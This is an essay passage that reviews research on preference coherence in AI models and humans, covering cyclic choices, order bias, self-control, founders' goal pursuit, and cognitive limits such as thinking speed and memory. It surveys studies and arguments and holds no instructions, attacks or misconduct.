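The models in that study only said what they preferred. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models from ten developers start work on whatever they chose. In one experiment, a model picked one of two questions and answered it. Most of the questions came from the website Quora. In another, a model picked one of two professional tasks from a set called GDPval and started work on it.

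With the Quora questions, cycles were rarer in more capable models. The correlation between a model's rate of cycles (on a logarithmic scale) and its score on a capability index was −0.67, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation and 0 would be no linear relation. More capable models also had stronger preferences, meaning that they came closer to always choosing the same option from a pair.

Part of this trend arises because some models tend to pick whichever option comes first, or whichever comes second. If a model always picks the first option and the experimenter puts the options in random order, its choices are random, and a quarter of the sets will form cycles. When Wang and colleagues left out the models with a strong bias of this kind, 14 remained for the Quora questions. The correlation weakened to −0.60, and the correlation based only on the models' rank order weakened to −0.43,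 which could be due to chance. For the professional tasks, 13 models remained, and the correlation was only −0.25.

Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered results, because a model with cyclic preferences is incoherent whatever the cause. That is true by definition, but premise 4 is about conflicting drives and aims, and a tendency to pick the first option is closer to a habit. If weak models are incoherent mainly because of this habit, they provide little evidence about how conflicting aims affect an agent.

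### How much the questions matter

Later experiments have mostly confirmed that capable models rarely produce cycles in simple choices, but have found that other inconsistencies persist. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested choices between financial portfolios. The share of sets without a cycle ranged from 95.7% for a small model to 100% for a much larger one and for OpenAI's leading models. But irrelevant options affected the models' choices, as decoys affected the animals' choices.

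In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) varied the options in the kind of choice Mazeika and colleagues had used, and concluded that earlier researchers may have overstated how coherent the models were. A model that prefers one outcome to another should also prefer an improved version of the first to the second. Graham and colleagues, describing this work, note that models at every level of capability often failed to do so. Models that had time to reason were less incoherent than those that answered at once.

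Averaging can also make a model look more coherent than it is. Suppose a model chooses option A over option B 90% of the time when A comes first and 20% of the time when B comes first. Its preference reverses with the order of the options, but the average over both orders is 55%, which looks like a mild, steady preference for A.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found many reversals of this kind. They showed five models pairs of moral violations, such as an act of physical harm and an act of disloyalty, and asked which was worse. They tested each model on six sets of violations, each in two orders, for 60 tests in total. A single ranking fitted the choices in 36 tests when the model had to choose the higher-ranked violation at least half the time, but in only eight when it had to do so at least 90% of the time. In 26 of the 30 comparisons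 between the two orders, reversing the order changed the ranking or where the choices broke transitivity.

When the researchers pooled each model's answers, four of the five models appeared to have a coherent ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation. For at least three of the four, the pooled ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate tests. Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over both orders of the options, which may partly explain their low rate of cycles. But the moral dilemmas are a harsher test, because Wasson and colleagues recorded each model's first word without letting it reason.

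Forced choices can also make a coherent agent look inconsistent. If a model has no preference between two outcomes but has to choose one, trivial details may decide its answer. Graham and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4o had to choose between saving people of different nationalities. When the experimenters added a neutral option, it chose that option every time. Its earlier answers may have varied because it was indifferent.

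### Why the results conflict

These researchers use one word for several properties, and an agent can gain one of them while it loses another.

| Researchers | What counts as incoherence | What happens as capability rises |
|---|---|---|
| Sohl-Dickstein | Whatever each scientist understood by the word | It increases |
| Hägele and colleagues | Variation as a share of all error | It falls on easy questions and may rise on hard ones |
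| Graham and colleagues | Variation between answers, in the same data | It falls |
| Mazeika and colleagues | Cycles among stated preferences | It falls |
| Wang and colleagues | Cycles among choices of task | It falls, less clearly once biased models are left out |

A skilled surgeon could fit every row. She does more kinds of things than a novice, so her behavior is harder for an outsider to summarize. She no longer makes a beginner's consistent mistakes, so her few remaining errors are mostly unpredictable. Yet she would give the same advice about a patient on Monday as on Friday, and her ranking of treatments contains no cycles.

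A model can also rank outcomes consistently without working harder for the ones it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utility functions to the choices of seven models and correctly predicted 94% of the choices held out from the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. A panel of AI judges that was not told which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51% of the time, which is about chance. Directly telling the models to make an effort raised the figure to 77%.

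None of these measures captures the kind of incoherence that harms people most. Someone who resolves to save money every Sunday and breaks the resolution every Wednesday may have no cyclic preferences on either day. To find such contradictory overrides in an AI model, researchers would have to let it work on a long project and record how often it undid its own earlier work without new information. The experiments on long reasoning come closest, but they compare separate attempts at a task rather than earlier and later steps within one attempt.

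Correlations between models also don't show what causes what. Developers who train a model to reason better usually train it on more data and correct more of its unwanted behavior, so coherence may improve alongside capability without contributing to it. A better test is to change one and measure the other. Graham and colleagues did something close to this by accident. They asked models 175 questions, 20 times each, and counted how many incompatible positions each model took. They chose questions with clear-cut or high-stakes answers, so that neither ambiguity nor indifference could easily explain a contradiction. Sixteen ordinary models, including Claude Fable 5, took the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question on average.

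The researchers also tested versions of GPT-4.1 that had received extra training on narrow material, such as insecure computer code or politically slanted economics. These versions contradicted themselves much more. The one trained on insecure code gave five incompatible kinds of answer in 20 attempts when asked who it was. Its score on a test of school mathematics also fell by 16 percentage points, and another version's fell by 20. But several others became less coherent and still solved about 94% of the problems, as the original model did.

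A short mathematics problem is an easy test for an incoherent agent because it leaves little time for the agent to change its aim. These versions might do much worse on a task that took a month. Still, they kept the ability to reason through a problem after losing much of their consistency about who they were and what they valued. If humans are similar, overrides could spoil a person's projects without reducing their raw capability much.

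## Whether founders succeed by pursuing goals

The counterclaim is that goals are a better explanation than emotional reactions for how founders built giant companies. Such founders are too rare to study in large numbers, so it helps to first ask whether people in general do better in life when they choose more consistently or give in to impulses less often.

### Consistent choices and household wealth

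Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave an online task to 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, people divided points between two accounts, knowing that only one account would pay out and that each was equally likely to. The maximum number of points available usually differed between the accounts and changed every round. In one round, for example, a person might be able to have 100 points in the first account, 50 in the second, or a mixture. At the end, the computer picked a round at random and paid €0.25 for each point in the account that paid out.

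These choices resemble purchases at changing prices, so the researchers could score them with the efficiency index that economists use for shoppers. The average score was 0.881, or about 12% waste. People with low incomes wasted about three percentage points more than people with high incomes.

Choi and colleagues then compared the scores with wealth in 517 households, using the score of whoever managed the household's money. Among households with similar incomes, education, occupations and family structure, a consistency score one standard deviation higher was associated with 18% more wealth. Other versions of the analysis gave figures between 15% and 19%. The 18% estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 33%.

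Cognitive ability might explain this, since someone who is good with numbers could do well both at the task and at managing money. Some participants had taken a three-question test of whether people check their first thoughts. One question asks for the price of a ball if a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The intuitive answer is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. The correlation between scores on this test and consistency was only 0.19. When Choi and colleagues adjusted for the scores, the difference in wealth fell from 18% to about 16%. However, three questions are a crude measure of ability, and fewer than half of the participants had answered them, so the researchers gave everyone else the average score. Ability could therefore explain more of the difference than this adjustment removed.

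People can also get a high score while making foolish choices. Someone who put every point into the first account in all 25 rounds would score a perfect 1, even though they would often buy the more expensive points for no reason. Twenty-nine people did almost exactly this with one account or the other.

The association is much too small to explain great fortunes. The researchers estimate that a household with a perfect consistency score would have about 17% more wealth than a similar household with an average score, which is only 0.119 lower. For the median household, which had €93,000, that would mean about €109,000. The true effect may be larger, because 25 choices about points measure a person's consistency only roughly. The task also doesn't tempt or anger anybody, so we can learn little about overrides from it.

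### Self-control in childhood

Self-control is closer to what premise 1 is about. In *A gradient of childhood self-control predicts health, wealth, and public safety* (2011), Moffitt, Arseneault and colleagues followed about 1,000 children born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972 and 1973. When the children were between three and 11, parents, teachers, observers and eventually the children themselves reported several times on behaviour such as acting without thinking, losing patience and giving up on tasks. Of the participants still alive at 32, 96% took part again.

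*Childhood self-control linked with multiple outcomes at age 32* (Jarrett, 2011) compares the fifth of the children with the least self-control to the fifth with the most. As adults, 43% of the first group had committed crimes, compared with 13% of the second, and 27% had serious health problems, compared with 11%. *Children's Self-Control and the Health and Wealth of their Nation* (Moffitt, 2012), a lecture on the same children at 38, showed that income and savings habits also improved steadily from the bottom fifth to the top.

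Children with little self-control may also have lower IQs or poorer parents, and those comparisons don't account for either. In a fact sheet about the study, Duke University (2011) reports that self-control still predicted health, money problems and criminal convictions after the researchers accounted for both. The team also studied 500 pairs of non-identical twins in Britain. The twin with less self-control at age five was more likely than the other to smoke, do badly at school and behave antisocially at 12. Twins grow up in the same family, so their parents' wealth can't explain the difference. Moffitt adds that her team took differences in intelligence and birth weight into account. However, non-identical twins differ genetically, so other inherited traits may have contributed.

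Some of the harm came from a few mistakes with lasting effects. Children with less self-control were more likely to leave school without qualifications, start smoking or have an unplanned baby as teenagers, and these events partly accounted for their difficulties as adults.

Koepp, Watts and colleagues (2023), in *Attention and behavior problems in childhood predict adult financial status*, repeated the analysis with 1,168 Americans and 16,506 Britons. They first used controls like those in the original study, including IQ and parents' occupations, then added measures of the child's home life and school achievement. The table shows the difference in each outcome, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in childhood problem behaviour.

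| Outcome | US, original controls | US, added controls | UK, original controls | UK, added controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest qualification | −0.22 | −0.13 | −0.13 | −0.08 |
| Annual earnings | −0.08 | −0.05 | −0.07 | −0.04 |

The added controls remove a good part of each association. They may remove too much, because self-control probably helps children do well at school, and holding school achievement constant leaves out any benefit that comes through it. But even with the original controls, the relation with earnings is so weak that knowing two people's self-control as children would hardly help predict which of them earned more as an adult.

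Koepp and colleagues also object to calling these measures "self-control", since they mostly count impulsive, hyperactive, inattentive and aggressive behaviour. In the American data, attention problems best predicted how far people went in education, while hyperactivity and impulsivity best predicted whether they had been to jail. A child who stares out of the window isn't necessarily acting on a strong emotion or undoing earlier work. The educational results therefore support Premise 1 less than they might seem to.

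The research on the Dutch households and the three groups of children makes it plausible that steadier people do somewhat better. But it is about ordinary incomes and troubles, and a founder needs to do far more than avoid those troubles.

### Founders' goals and the growth of their companies

The best-known evidence that goals improve performance comes from goal-setting research, which the psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham developed over several decades. In a typical experiment, researchers give some people a specific, difficult target and tell others only to do their best. Those with the target generally achieve more. When researchers assign the targets at random, differences in ability can't explain the result. But most of the tasks are far shorter and simpler than building a company, and participants usually don't choose their own goals.

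Locke also studied founders. For *The relationship of entrepreneurial traits, skill, and motivation to subsequent venture growth*, Baum and Locke (2004) collected data over six years from 229 entrepreneurs who ran companies in a single industry, and from 106 of their associates. The founders' goals, their confidence that they could do what the company required, and the vision of the company's future that they communicated to others directly predicted how much the company grew. Baum and Locke found that passion for the work, tenacity and skill at finding resources affected growth indirectly, through those three factors.

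As an invented example, suppose passionate founders aim for 20% annual growth, other founders aim for 10%, and each extra percentage point in the goal adds half a point to actual growth. Companies with passionate founders would then grow five points faster. But if a passionate founder and a dispassionate one both aimed for 20%, their companies would grow equally fast, because passion affects growth only by changing the goal.

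This pattern partly supports the counterclaim, since founders' goals predicted growth more directly than their feelings did. The goals came before the growth, so the growth cannot have caused them. But a founder who has had promising talks with a large customer has good reason to set an ambitious goal, and the company might have grown just as fast without that goal. Researchers would have to assign goals to founders at random to rule this out.

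*A multidimensional model of venture growth* (Baum, Locke and Smith, 2001) tested a broader model on 307 companies that made architectural woodwork. Even in this fairly simple business, the chief executive's motivation was one of several factors that directly predicted growth, along with the executive's specific skills and the company's competitive strategy. None of the evidence concerns companies of the size that the counterclaim is about.

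Elon Musk's plan for Tesla illustrates goal pursuit on that scale. In a post on the company's website in August 2006, he wrote that Tesla would build a sports car, use the money to build an affordable car, and use that money to build an even more affordable one. It began delivering the sports car in 2008, a large saloon in 2012 and a cheaper saloon in 2017. Tesla funded this with money from investors and a US government loan as well as sales. Musk changed the means while keeping the same goal, as goal pursuit requires. However, several other electric-car companies from the same years went bankrupt, though their founders presumably also had plans.

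### Founders who begin without a fixed goal

Saras Sarasvathy, who studies entrepreneurship, disputes the idea that founders choose a goal and work backwards from it. She distinguishes two ways of reasoning (Perry et al., 2012). In causation, a person takes a particular effect as given and selects the means to bring it about, while in effectuation, a person takes the available means as given and selects among the effects those means could produce.

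In an interview with the University of Virginia, Sarasvathy compares effectuation to cooking with whatever is in the kitchen. If a neighbour brings an unexpected ingredient, the whole dish may change. An effectual founder likewise starts with her skills, her education and the people she knows. Some of those people join her and bring resources of their own, and they work out together what the company will do.

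Sarasvathy developed this account by studying expert entrepreneurs. She required experts to have at least ten years' experience founding and running companies, and to have started more than one. In her account, founders rely more on effectual reasoning at the beginning, when they can't predict the market, and more on causation as the company and its market become more predictable.

This is a problem for the version of the counterclaim in which a founder decides at 25 to build a giant company and spends the next 20 years carrying out the plan. Someone looking back on a success can easily mistake a goal that emerged in the fifth year for one that was there from the start. The problem is smaller for a version that only requires consistent choices. The cook has no recipe but still wants a good dinner, and will reject a combination that tastes bad. A utility function that ranks dinners could describe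 all the cook's choices.

Effectuation weakens the link between pursuing goals and having a single goal. A bakery founder might start selling her ovens because a customer asks for one, then give up baking because ovens are more profitable. If she wanted a profitable business all along, she has changed only her means, but if she wanted to bake, she has changed her goal. Her history fits both descriptions. To tell which is right, an observer would need to know whether she would have turned down the ovens if they had been slightly less profitable than bread.

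Sarasvathy's experts also had to have stayed in business for years to qualify for her study. Other people may have started with what they had, found nothing worthwhile to do with it and gone back to a job. Interviews with experts can show how successful founders think, but not whether thinking this way makes success more likely.

### Why people stay in businesses that pay badly

Most founders would be doing poorly if money were their only goal. In *Does entrepreneurship pay?*, Hamilton (2000) compared the self-employed with employees and found that most entrepreneurs had lower initial earnings and slower earnings growth. After ten years in business, the median entrepreneur earned 35% less than they would have in paid employment. He found no evidence that less able employees were more likely to become self-employed, and he concluded that self-employment has substantial benefits other than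 money.

Starting a business can be worth trying even if the pay is poor on average. Dillon and Stanton (2017), in *Self-Employment Dynamics and the Returns to Entrepreneurship*, point out that someone whose business disappoints can return to a job. Suppose a woman could earn £40,000 a year as an employee, which is £400,000 over ten years. If she starts a business, it has a 25% chance of paying her £80,000 a year and a 75% chance of paying her £20,000. She will find out which after one year.

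| | Income over ten years if she can't go back | Income over ten years if she can |
|---|---|---|
| Business does well (25%) | £800,000 | £800,000 |
| Business does badly (75%) | £200,000 | £380,000 |
| Average | £350,000 | £485,000 |

If a founder can return to her old job, starting a business is worth more on average than keeping the job, even though it will probably pay less in the first year. But this option cannot explain Hamilton's finding that people still earn less after ten years in business, because anyone who used it would have left long before. People who stay that long for less money must want something else, or keep expecting to earn more.

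Founders likely also want control over their own work. Noam Wasserman, who studies founders, describes a trade-off between becoming rich and remaining in charge. A company often needs outside money and experienced managers to grow, and both usually reduce the founder's control. Suppose a founder can keep all of a company worth £2 million, or end up with a tenth of one worth £100 million and no longer run it. The second option is worth five times as much, but choosing the first is consistent if she values being in charge highly enough.

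As with the saver's anger, this explanation needs evidence besides the behaviour it is meant to explain. It is more convincing if the same person also turned down well-paid jobs with a strict boss, or said before starting the business that independence mattered more to them than income.

Another possibility is overconfidence, which concerns beliefs rather than preferences. If the woman in the example thought the business had a 60% chance of doing well, she would expect it to bring in £560,000 even without the option of returning to work. She would then leave her job even in that case, although she ought to keep it. Her choices could still be coherent, since coherent beliefs can be wrong. Overconfidence may also be common among the founders of giant companies, because many people who judged their chances more accurately would never have started.

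Hamilton's median entrepreneur is a poor guide to such founders. 80,000 Hours' *What the literature says about the earnings of entrepreneurs* describes research that separated people who had incorporated their businesses from those who had not. The incorporated group had done well on aptitude tests and had already earned more than similar employees before working for themselves, while the unincorporated group had scored lower and earned less. The people who gained most from self-employment had high ability and had been in minor trouble with the law as teenagers.

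That last result seems to conflict with the findings from Dunedin, where childhood impulsiveness predicted both criminal convictions and money problems. One possible explanation is that able teenagers often break rules on purpose, because they think a rule is pointless or expect to get away with it, so their rule-breaking may be a form of goal pursuit. Another is that a taste for risk does harm on average but helps a few people who have the ability to exploit it.

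### What stories about winners leave out

Much of the popular support for the counterclaim comes from biographies of founders who worked all night, slept at the factory and refused to give up. Even if these stories are accurate, they do not show whether single-mindedness leads to success, because they omit the founders who did the same and failed.

Suppose 10,000 people start companies, ten of the companies become giants, and nine of those ten have single-minded founders. To tell whether single-mindedness made success more likely, we would also need to know how many of the 10,000 were single-minded.

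| Single-minded founders among the 10,000 | Share of them who build a giant | Share of the others who build a giant | Effect of single-mindedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.18% | 0.02% | Success is nine times as likely |
| 9,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% | None |
| 9,900 | 0.09% | 1.00% | Success is about 11 times less likely |

A reader of the ten founders' biographies could not tell these cases apart. Even in the most favourable case, 4,991 of the 5,000 single-minded founders do not build a giant company. Single-mindedness could be almost necessary for building one and still be a very poor predictor of it. The research by Baum and Locke partly avoids this problem by comparing founders whose companies grew at different rates, but it doesn't include the extreme cases.

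Luck adds to the difficulty. Suppose 1,000 equally able and determined founders each face ten crises, with an even chance of surviving each one. About one founder will survive all ten, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and will have a story about ten bold decisions that turned out well. The other 999 may have made equally good decisions, and nothing about the survivor's character explains the difference. In real crises, skill surely improves the odds, but the more founders there are and the more crises each one faces, the more luck the most successful will usually have had.

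A founder also does very little of a giant company's work. If 100,000 employees each work 2,000 hours a year, they work 200 million hours in total. A founder who works 80 hours a week for 50 weeks adds 4,000 hours, or 0.002% of that total. Those hours may matter far more than most, since a founder can decide what everyone else works on. Still, no founder designs every part, answers every customer and negotiates every contract, so the company's achievements are a poor measure of what one mind can do.

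A company may be more consistent than its founder. An angry founder who wants to cancel a contract may have to persuade a finance director, a lawyer and a board, and the anger may have passed by the time they meet. A published budget makes a change of mind visible and embarrassing. These arrangements restrain the founder as a locked savings account restrains a saver, except that other people decide when to lift the restriction. A coherent series of company decisions is therefore weaker evidence of a coherent founder than it seems. Some founders may succeed because they have built an organisation that prevents their impulses from doing damage.

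### Emotion as part of the explanation

In the model that Baum and Locke tested, passion affected growth through goals, confidence and vision. On this account, emotional reactions and goals can both contribute to the same achievement, so it makes little sense to treat them as alternatives, as the counterclaim does.

Emotions can help founders pursue their goals. Grief may lead a woman whose mother died of a disease to found a company to treat it. Pride may keep her going after the first two drugs fail. Fear of running out of money may make her check the accounts every morning, the kind of useful interruption Herbert Simon described. None of these feelings overrides her aim, and without them she might have no aim strong enough to last 15 years.

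The same feelings can also work against her. If she fires her best chemist in a rage and the next day offers him a higher salary to return, she is paying to reverse her own choice. Pride could also keep her working on the third drug long after the evidence has turned against it. This isn't a contradictory override, because she never reverses anything, but she has stopped pursuing a goal, because the evidence no longer affects what she does. Until the trial results arrive, outsiders can't distinguish this stubbornness from the persistence that biographers praise.

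For this reason, the counterclaim could be true even if founders are passionate, and premise 1 could be true even if they have ambitious plans. To test between the two, a researcher could use company records to count the decisions that founders reversed without new information, and compare companies that became giants with similar ones that did not. If the founders of giants reversed fewer decisions even before their companies took off, the counterclaim would have much better support than it has now.

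### One project and the rest of a life

A founder who rarely undoes his own work at the office may do so constantly elsewhere. For example, he may promise every week to be home for dinner, break the promise, pay for an expensive holiday to make up for it, and then cancel the holiday. An investor who sees only the company would consider him unusually single-minded, and his family would probably disagree.

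Some evidence suggests that self-control extends across different parts of life. Children in the Dunedin study who had little self-control later tended to have worse health, more money problems and less skill as parents. But these are averages over hundreds of people, and many individuals could still be disciplined in one area and not in another. Choosing founders whose companies succeeded also selects for people who were steady in business, whatever they were like in the rest of their lives.

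Musk's purchase of Twitter shows how hard it can be to judge such cases. In April 2022 he agreed to buy the company for about $44 billion. In July his lawyers wrote that he was ending the agreement, mainly because of a dispute over the number of fake accounts. Twitter sued, and he completed the purchase in October at the original price. He reversed his choice twice, but each time circumstances had changed. Technology shares had fallen sharply by July, when his lawyers cited the dispute, and the lawsuit then changed what it would cost him to withdraw. The episode therefore doesn't meet the definition of a contradictory override, whatever part his feelings played.

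### What the counterclaim would do to each premise

If the counterclaim is true, and the founders of giant companies owe their success mainly to the steady pursuit of goals, then Premise 1 is false as a claim about everyone at all times, though it could still be true of most people. The founders would have drives and tempers like anyone else, but these would not undo their work often enough to stop it. The differences between the Dunedin children also suggest that overrides vary a great deal between people. Duke University reports that children whose self-control improved did better as adults than their early scores predicted.

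Premise 2 would also be weaker. A fairly simple utility function might predict most of what such a founder does at work, such as which products she drops and which offers she refuses, though it need not predict how she behaves at home. The premise would still hold for whole lives, but not for some long and important projects. That would be a problem for the claim that overrides make it impossible for humans to pursue a goal for long.

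The counterclaim, if true, would support premise 3. If the people who achieve most also work against themselves least, coherence probably makes people more effective, especially in a business where gains compound for decades. But this would be evidence about effectiveness, not raw capability, and the evidence on effectuation suggests that people can do well in uncertain conditions before they have settled on a specific goal. The counterclaim therefore fits the moderate version of premise 3, but gives no reason to think that very high capability requires near-perfect coherence.

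Premise 4 would become harder to defend. If incoherence were what separates humans from superintelligence, people who had largely overcome it should be approaching superintelligence, but the most single-minded founders are not. They can't outperform the best surgeons, mathematicians, translators and composers in those fields. In Sohl-Dickstein's formula, the fraction of their capability that they apply coherently may be close to 1, at least during working hours, but their total capability is still human.

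Someone who accepts premise 4 could reply that even these founders are far from coherent, and that their remaining incoherence explains their limits. If so, more consistent people should also have noticeably greater raw capability. Among the Dutch participants, the correlation between consistency and the reasoning test was 0.19, which means that either one accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the other. Better measures of both might raise that figure, but it would have to be much higher before inconsistency looked like the main obstacle.

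Founders who reach the limits of their own ability usually hire people, such as an engineer who understands batteries or a lawyer who knows the regulations, rather than try to become more single-minded. A company of 100,000 people can do many things its founder could never do alone. Most of that capability comes from its employees' additional knowledge and working hours, even though coordinating them becomes harder as the company grows.

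## Other explanations of the limits of human intelligence

People have limited time, memory and knowledge. These limits would hold back human intelligence even if nobody acted against their own aims, so they are alternatives to the explanation in premise 4. Some of them may also explain why people are incoherent.

### The speed of thought

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Zheng and Meister count the different actions a person could have taken in a given time and ignore variations that don't matter to the task, such as how hard a typist hits the keys. An expert types 120 words a minute, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is

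2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

Slow fingers don't seem to explain why people process information slowly. In blindfold speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, then solves it blindfolded from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so memorising one means taking in about 65 bits. One record-holder did this in 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second, even though memorising requires hardly any movement.

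| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing the video game *StarCraft* professionally | 10 |
| Memorising a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

By comparison, the light-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister think much of the gap arises because the senses process many things in parallel, while deliberate thought handles one thing at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another, although a player who could examine them all at once would have a great advantage. This may be because brains first evolved to steer animals, and an animal can only be in one place. That doesn't explain how the brain imposes the restriction, which Meister told Scientific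 American is "a deep mystery".

The estimate depends on what one counts. *What Needs to be Known* (2025) cites research that puts speech at about 39 bits per second counting sounds and about 13 counting words. Zimmer (2024) reported in the *New York Times* that the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei accepted the argument for conscious tasks, but would expect a vastly higher figure if it included the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a stumble. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, adds that the figure covers only choices that change the outcome of a task, and that the brain might still process plans or meanings faster internally.

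The rate is also a poor measure of how good the thinking is. If a chess position allows 32 legal moves, choosing one conveys five bits. A grandmaster who thinks for ten minutes produces 0.008 bits per second, and a beginner who moves every two seconds produces 2.5. The grandmaster is limited by how many lines of play she can examine in ten minutes, so thinking about one thing at a time explains human limits better than the figure of 10 bits per second does.

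### Memory, signalling and energy

*Artificial Stupidity* cites a classic estimate that people can hold about seven items in working memory, give or take two. Someone who compares 20 flats by price, size, light, noise and distance from work has 100 facts to consider. She can write them down, but she can think about only a few at once. Removing her overrides would not change that limit. A larger working memory, however, might make her more consistent, because she would be less likely to weigh noise heavily for one flat and forget it for the next.

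Nerve fibres carry signals at no more than about 100 metres per second, roughly two million times slower than light travels through an optical cable. Larger brains have longer connections, which should make them slower. Jiang describes a proposal by the neuroscientist György Buzsáki and colleagues that a small number of thick, fast fibres make up for the extra distance. Mammals' brains grew several thousandfold during evolution, yet the rhythms of their electrical activity hardly changed. Brains could therefore grow without slowing down much, but they did not become faster.

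The brain's need for energy may also have limited human intelligence. *Efficiently irrational* (Glimcher, 2022) estimates that the brain uses about 400 of the 2,000 kilocalories a person eats each day. If a brain with ten times the precision and capacity used ten times the energy, its owner would have to eat 5,600 kilocalories a day, almost three times as much. For most of human history, the extra intelligence probably wouldn't have been worth the effort of finding that much food, whereas the owner of a computer can buy more electricity.

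Energy is a poor explanation for the slowness of conscious thought, though. *Brain activity and cognition* reports that a blowfly uses about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules to process one bit of visual information. At that rate, the brain's 400 kilocalories a day would be enough to process about 400 trillion bits per second. The energy needed per bit varies between types of neuron, but it would have to be enormously higher to limit a person to 10 bits per second. Zheng and Meister also note that a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person does.

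### A young civilisation and a short life

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested that humans are probably the least intelligent species that could have started a technological civilisation, because they were the first to become capable of it. People began to farm only about 10,000 years ago, or 400 generations of 25 years, which is little time for evolution to raise intelligence much further.

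Bostrom's suggestion explains why human ability might be close to the minimum that civilisation requires, but not which abilities people lack. Someone who accepts premise 4 could say that steadiness is one of them. Hunger and fear are far older than humanity, while plans that take decades are recent, so evolution may not have had time to reconcile the two. The suggestion is compatible with premise 4, although it applies equally to memory and speed.

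In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, the psychologist Thomas Griffiths (2020) argues that people have limited time, computation and communication. A human life lasts less than a million hours, which limits how much experience a person can learn from. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from more than 400 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A person speaking without a break would need over 5,000 years to say that many words.

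People have limited computation, so they must break problems into parts. Fast human solvers of the Rubik's cube use about 50 moves, because they memorise sequences of moves and work towards intermediate goals, such as finishing one side. Computers have found solutions of at most 20 moves for every arrangement, but those solutions have so little structure that they fill a gigantic table, while the human method fits in a short booklet.

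Limited communication means people can't copy what is in their brains. If a surgeon needs 15 years of training, her successor also needs about 15, however well she teaches. Griffiths sees language, teaching and writing partly as ways around this limit. Bostrom notes that advanced software agents might copy themselves exactly, swap memories, download skills and redesign their own minds.

Each limit makes the others worse. With more time, a person could partly make up for a small brain by thinking for longer, and with better communication, they could draw more on other people's thinking. Overrides also waste some of the million hours, but removing them would not give anyone a second lifetime of experience, let alone the many lifetimes of play from which the program AlphaGo learned to beat one of the world's best Go players.

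### Incoherence as a symptom

Limited computation may also cause incoherence. Griffiths describes rational meta-reasoning, in which an agent works out how much thought a problem deserves. Suppose two phone contracts differ in value by £3, and comparing them properly would take a customer an hour that she values at £10. She does better to pick one quickly, even if that makes her choices inconsistent and she would pick the other next week.

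Falk Lieder and Griffiths developed this approach into resource-rational analysis, which treats human thought as the best use of limited mental resources. Bhui, Lai and Gershman use it in *Resource-rational decision making* to explain why people's choices vary at random, why people judge outcomes against a reference point and why they tend to repeat earlier choices.

Glimcher applies the same reasoning to neurons. A neuron can fire only within a limited range of rates, and its firing is imprecise. If it used that range to represent every value from a sweet to a house, it could hardly distinguish between two sweets. It is more efficient to use most of the range for the values that are likely to come up, and to adjust when circumstances change. But the same object can then produce different signals on different occasions.

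In one experiment that Glimcher describes, hungry people stated the most they would pay for each of 30 snacks, about 70 cents on average. Some then spent 300 trials bidding only on snacks they valued little. When they bid on the full range again, they offered about 10% more than before, and the difference faded over the next few dozen bids. People who had been bidding on their favourite snacks offered less than before. A person might therefore bid 70 cents for a snack and later 77 cents for the same one, without any conflict between drives.

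Glimcher concludes that people's inconsistencies come from limited precision rather than from several selves competing for control. When people choose between money now and money later, activity in the same brain regions tracks the value of both, even in people whose choices are inconsistent. He also cites three reviews that together cover hundreds of studies. Hayden and Niv's doubts about whether such activity represents value at all also apply here.

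Even if Glimcher is right about the brain, the saver may still have two sets of aims. A single signal could give spending a low value on Sunday and a high value on Wednesday. She doesn't need more precision to see that locking and unlocking her savings costs her £7 a week. Limited computation explains small variations in her bids for snacks much better than it explains her fees.

Glimcher's opening example could also have another explanation. Nick Leeson, a trader at Barings Bank, hid his losses and took ever larger risks to recover them. In 1995 his losses reached £827 million and bankrupted the bank. Glimcher thinks that Leeson's attitude to risk changed as he fell further below his reference point. But once Leeson expected to be ruined if anyone discovered the losses, losing more would have made little difference to him, while a large win could have saved him. A stable utility function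 could fit that behaviour.

### How a rough calculation reverses a preference

Glimcher concedes that his basic model can't explain clear reversals of preference when the context changes. In *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* (2016), Howes, Warren and colleagues show how imprecise calculation can produce such reversals. They modelled an experiment by the psychologist Douglas Wedell, which used gambles such as these.

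| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 83% | $12 | $9.96 |
| B | 67% | $15 | $10.05 |
| Decoy for A | 78% | $10 | $7.80 |
| Decoy for B | 62% | $13 | $8.06 |

People chose between A, B and one of two decoys. A's decoy was worse than A in both respects, and B's decoy was worse than B in both. In about 20% of the pairs of choices, people picked A when A's decoy was present and B when B's decoy was present. The opposite pattern was rarer.

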